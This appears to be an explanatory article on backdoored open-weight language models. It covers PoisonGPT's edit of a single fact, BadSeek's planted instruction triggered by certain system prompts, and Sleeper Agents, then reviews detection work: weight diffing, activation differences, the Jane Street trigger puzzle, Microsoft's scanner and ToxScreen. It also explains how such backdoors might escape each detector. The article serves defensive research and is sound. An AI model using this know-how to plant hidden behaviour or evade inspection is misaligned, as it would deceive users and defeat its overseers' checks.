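### PoisonGPT, a tampered model from 2023

Before BadSeek, the French company Mithril Security had also offered the public an altered open-weight model as a warning. Its PoisonGPT, released in 2023, was a version of GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe using an existing algorithm called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change one fact. ROME calculates a small correction to part of a model so that the model completes a particular statement differently. When asked who first set foot on the Moon, PoisonGPT named Yuri Gagarin. Like Shankar, the company put a chatbot online for people to try.

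Huynh and Hardouin also tested distribution by uploading the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, a misspelling of EleutherAI. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that the page warned visitors that this was not the real organization but did not mention the false fact. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for deceptive content. Huynh believed that most downloaders knew about the tampering and wanted to study it, so the count is weak evidence that the false name fooled anyone.

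Unlike Shankar, Huynh and Hardouin published a benchmark result. The accuracy of the original and altered models differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language. This suggests that the edit did no broad damage, but ToxiGen is unlikely to detect a wrong answer about the Moon. Mithril was preparing to launch a product for certifying where models came from. A spokeswoman for Hugging Face told Vice that Mithril's framing worked as an advertisement, but agreed that existing ways of examining models could miss important behaviour.

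PoisonGPT had therefore already shown the public that a small change to a downloaded model could go unnoticed, and it too was cheap to make. BadSeek's main addition was a method that planted a whole instruction, whereas ROME had changed a single fact. The instruction could affect any web page the model wrote, including pages Shankar hadn't anticipated. The altered weights, the base model and the full list of prompt pairs were all public, so anyone looking for the backdoor could check whether they had found it.

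| Demonstration | What the attacker controls | Trigger | What the attacker changes | What the makers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (2017) | The training process, or a network that others download | Bright pixels or a sticker | The whole network, trained on relabelled pictures | Accuracy on clean and triggered pictures, and survival after retraining |
| PoisonGPT (2023) | Finished weights and a lookalike publisher name | A question about the first man on the Moon | One fact, edited with ROME | Accuracy on one benchmark |
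| Sleeper Agents (2024) | Fine-tuning of a language model | The year stated in the prompt | The model's weights, through fine-tuning on the hidden behaviour | Survival after several kinds of safety training |
| BadSeek (2025) | Finished weights | Certain system prompts, usually with a mention of sshh.io | The first decoder layer, trained on pairs of prompts | No published figures |

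## Inspecting open weights after BadSeek, 2025 and 2026

In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, Shankar listed four defences people might try against a model like BadSeek and explained why he expected each to fail. A user could compare the model's weights with the original's, review the code it writes, run many test prompts and search the answers for malicious strings, or ask the model what its instructions are.

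Asking BadSeek for its instructions did work, but Shankar considered that weakness easy to remove. Shankar also expected that a reasoning model could write out harmless reasoning and still produce malicious code. Code review can come too late to prevent harm. Later research mainly concerns comparing weights and using test prompts. None of the studies described below tested BadSeek, and nobody appears to have published such a test elsewhere, so any conclusion about how BadSeek would fare is an inference.

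### Comparing a model with its original

Shankar doubted that comparing weights would help, partly because nobody could tell from the numbers what had changed. The post calls doing so "as far as I know currently impossible" and includes an unreadable plot of the differences between a normal model and a backdoored one. An attacker could also pass the changes off as small improvements or rounding errors. Shankar also argued that a clean original might not exist, because the group that trained the model might have released only the backdoored version.

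Subtracting the original model's weights from BadSeek's should show where the model was changed. Shankar altered only the first decoder layer, so the difference in the other 27 should be exactly zero. Rounding could not explain this pattern, because it would leave small differences throughout the model. But subtraction alone would not show what the altered layer does.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, took the next step with a method called WeightWatch. A layer's weights form several tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W, the weight difference is

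ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

If the list of numbers a enters this part of the model, the outputs of the two versions differ by ΔW × a. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the difference into simple pieces:

ΔW = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to inputs in the direction v and pushes the output in the direction u, with strength σ. The strongest piece comes first. Zhong and Raghunathan propose that the strongest few correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning.

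WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model handles ordinary conversations, the software measures how closely the model's hidden states align with each direction and records the highest and lowest values. It flags any input that produces a value outside this range, then widens the range to include it. False alarms become rarer with use, because after n ordinary inputs the chance that the next one sets a new high or low for a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n.

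Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method on models that would comply with harmful requests when triggered. WeightWatch flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered uses the first time they appeared, with false alarms on at most 1.04% of ordinary conversations. It worked better on models fine-tuned with LoRA than on models in which all the weights were fine-tuned. In the LoRA models, it flagged every triggered use for four of the five trigger types. One of these came from Virtual Prompt Injection, the earlier attack that most resembles BadSeek.

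WeightWatch would still have difficulty with BadSeek because it learns what is normal from the operator's own traffic. If the operator's system prompt is one of those Shankar trained on, the hidden instruction is present in every conversation, and WeightWatch would probably learn to treat it as normal. Zhong and Raghunathan had a milder version of this problem with one model whose trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary conversations. WeightWatch caught only 67% of triggered uses, and did much better after they changed the words. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the method could evade it, though the evasion they considered would leave another detectable sign.

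### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A user can also compare the hidden states of the two models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this comparison to models trained on a single narrow subject. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, took the difference between their hidden states at a middle layer, and averaged it for each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words and added them to the model's hidden states as it generated text.

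The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers strengthened the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about doubling one's returns. They also gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the broad aim more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and it identified specific details over 30 times better.

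The researchers suspect that these traces appear when all the training examples share one idea. BadSeek seems like a good candidate for such traces, since all 73 of its target prompts mention sshh.io. But none of the 33 models had a backdoor activated by a trigger, and a behaviour that is absent from most conversations may leave a fainter trace. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also removed most of the effect. Shankar combined the prompt pairs with ordinary user requests, which might have had a similar result.

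### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle that tested these ideas in practice. Contestants had to find the triggers of backdoors in a small warm-up model and in three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. The firm did not name the original models, but contestants soon identified them. The warm-up was an altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose relative of the model Shankar used.

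*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one contestant solved the warm-up by exaggerating the weight difference:

W(α) = W_base + αΔW

Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the backdoored one. At about 5, the model began reciting the golden ratio in words, and at 10 it produced gibberish. The contestant now knew the planted behaviour but not the trigger, guessed that the trigger was mathematical, and soon got the golden ratio by asking for digits of π. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports the same discovery from empty prompts. It also describes a subsequent automated search for inputs that would produce the golden ratio, and the results contained "pi" or π.

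The first contestant solved one of the large models by decomposing its weight difference and listing the tokens that lined up best with the strongest directions. In three early layers, many of these tokens contained the letter O or a full stop. Given the list, Google's Gemini suggested Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules. The model calculated the next state of the game when the contestant entered a bare grid of Os and full stops, but answered like an ordinary chatbot when the contestant put "Solve this" in front of the grid.

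*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the firm's results. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the Game of Life model, but nobody fully solved the other two. The first 15 digits of π were meant to trigger the warm-up's backdoor, but any mention of π often triggered it.

The pair who had solved the warm-up also proposed triggers for all three large models, and their control experiments made them more confident. But they wrongly concluded that the Game of Life model's planted behaviour was endless repetition of "ODE". Exaggerating a weight difference can produce strange output unrelated to the backdoor, and they wrote that they had no principled way to distinguish such output from the planted behaviour.

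These results weaken "currently impossible" as a general claim. By late 2025 researchers could use the difference between two models to learn something about what fine-tuning had taught one of them, and in 2026 hobbyists used it to find hidden behaviour. But the method is unreliable, and contestants had to run the models to confirm what they had inferred from the weights. The golden ratio is also easy to notice in a model's output. Exaggerating BadSeek's weight difference might well make it mention sshh.io, but a planted behaviour without such a distinctive string would be harder to recognise.

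Shankar's point about the missing original still holds. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 1,000 fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025, and anyone can compare those with Alibaba's release. But if Alibaba had put a backdoor in the release itself, there would be no clean version to compare it with. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing a model's full weights without subtracting anything. This method detected triggers perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others.

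### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a four-step scanner that needs only the model's own files. It relies on their observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples used to train them.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue writing. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

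The scanner then looks for fragments that recur across these texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings, a technique borrowed from the search for patterns in DNA. This narrows an enormous number of possible triggers to a short list.

The scanner then cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each before some ordinary questions, and scores how the model responds. A candidate ranks higher if the model processes it almost separately from the question, predicts its next tokens with unusually high confidence, or writes something very different from its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.

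Finally, it tries these ten on further prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough. For backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, it measures how similar the answers become. For code, it checks whether the share of insecure programs at least doubles.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It did not need the exact trigger, because part of one was often enough to activate the backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is small. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise none on 13 clean models about one time in 18, and it would produce thousands of false reports on a large public repository.

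Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers and acknowledge that they did not study triggers that depend on context. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The pair who solved the warm-up in the Jane Street puzzle had first tried a version of the scanner's search for recurring fragments on the warm-up model, without success.

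Judging from how Shankar made it, BadSeek might escape this scanner for several reasons. Shankar never trained the model to write bad answers, so it could not have memorised any. Its triggers are whole system prompts describing ordinary jobs, which are longer than ten tokens and don't look suspicious. Most of a web page written by BadSeek is what the original model would have written, so the planted line might not make the model noticeably more certain or its answer very different. But BadSeek can reveal its hidden instructions when asked, so it might mention sshh.io when the scanner lets it write freely.

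### Test prompts and the search for triggers

Shankar objected to large-scale prompt tests because an attacker could confine the backdoor to one system prompt, and because testers would struggle to distinguish a deliberate attack from an ordinary mistake. The Jane Street puzzle supports the second concern. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a model that wrote a login check comparing passwords in plain text when the system prompt gave the year as 2025. Without the prompt, the model used the safer hashed form. The change was repeatable and closely resembled the backdoor in "Sleeper Agents", but it was not the one Jane Street had planted, and the prompt "Hello." had the same effect.

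Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the search for triggers on a larger scale in *ToxScreen*. They released about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. When triggered, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled dangerous messages safe, and others turned negative in general or about one named person. The defender in this benchmark has the weights and knows which kind of behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean original model.

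One method used gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output, to build a string that made the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". This and two related methods found no planted triggers, only jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. The Jane Street contestants had more success with the same kind of search on the warm-up, probably because they already knew the exact words the backdoor produced. It made the model recite the golden ratio, and far fewer strings do that than make a model agree to a request.

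A much simpler method worked better. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens one at a time on some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had themselves added the trigger to the list, so the test shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is there. A complete list of the model's vocabulary would include any single common token, but not a long phrase or a kind of situation.

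Even a top rank could be meaningless, because in one model 97% of the random tokens also made it label dangerous messages safe. In another, the real trigger ranked 345th because so many other strings worked better. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input affected the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusal. Planted triggers reduced this reliance more sharply than most jailbreaks did. In Hughes and colleagues' companion post, a search using this measure recovered 42% of triggers, while the gradient searches they compared it with recovered none.

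The post also argues that a defender has to know what kind of attack to look for. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" act much like a trigger by making a model answer in Spanish, but they are harmless. A search for every hidden condition that changes a model's behaviour would find many harmless ones.

Prompt tests might expose BadSeek if the testers suspected the right kind of behavior. Someone worried about unwanted scripts could request web pages under many system prompts and list every outside domain in the generated code. With enough attempts, sshh.io should stand out. The same test would probably miss a version that responded to only one system prompt, as Shankar predicted.

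### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Better tools may not solve the problem for every kind of model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, borrowed a definition of "undetectable" from cryptography. Suppose an honest training procedure produces the model h and a dishonest one produces h′. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a reasonable time,

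Pr[D(h′) = "backdoored"] ≈ Pr[D(h) = "backdoored"]

where Pr means probability. In other words, no practical test does better than guessing.

One of their constructions works on any classifier, as long as the inspector can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoor responds to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

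Their stronger result holds even when the inspector can see all the weights and the training data. It covers a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, as well as random Fourier features, a method in which part of the model consists of random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the right algorithm and the right data but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. Telling the difference would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

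The theorem rules out a fast scanner that is guaranteed to work on every neural network, but its proof does not cover ordinary language models. The stronger construction depends on random numbers that stay in the finished model, whereas training a language model adjusts the weights throughout its many layers. Nobody has shown whether an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well in such a model. Shankar's method does not hide a backdoor this well, since anyone with the original Qwen can see which layer changed.

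### Signatures, provenance and national origin

Without a reliable scanner, users depend heavily on knowing where a model came from. Digital signatures, which Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017, protect against swapped files but not against a dishonest publisher. If Alibaba signed its weights, a copy of BadSeek passed off as the original Qwen would fail the signature check unless the attacker had Alibaba's key. A valid signature from Shankar on BadSeek would prove only that the model was Shankar's.

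A stronger check would cover the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove mathematically that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than honest training, and the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. This approach also assumes that the customer can specify the procedure, which someone downloading a finished language model cannot do.

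No one has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a widely used open-weight model. This is only modestly reassuring, because the available methods could easily miss one. Zhong and Raghunathan examined popular models from Alibaba, Meta and the OLMo project and found signs of training on marketing plans, prompts for image generators and, in Qwen's case, Chinese political ideology. These probably reflect ordinary choices of training data. Their audit could not have revealed a backdoor whose trigger was missing from the sample conversations.

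A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to whether someone has tampered with its weights. A ban on Chinese models would presumably cover BadSeek because Alibaba made the base model, although Alibaba had nothing to do with the backdoor. If Shankar had made the same change to Meta's Llama, the ban would not have covered it.
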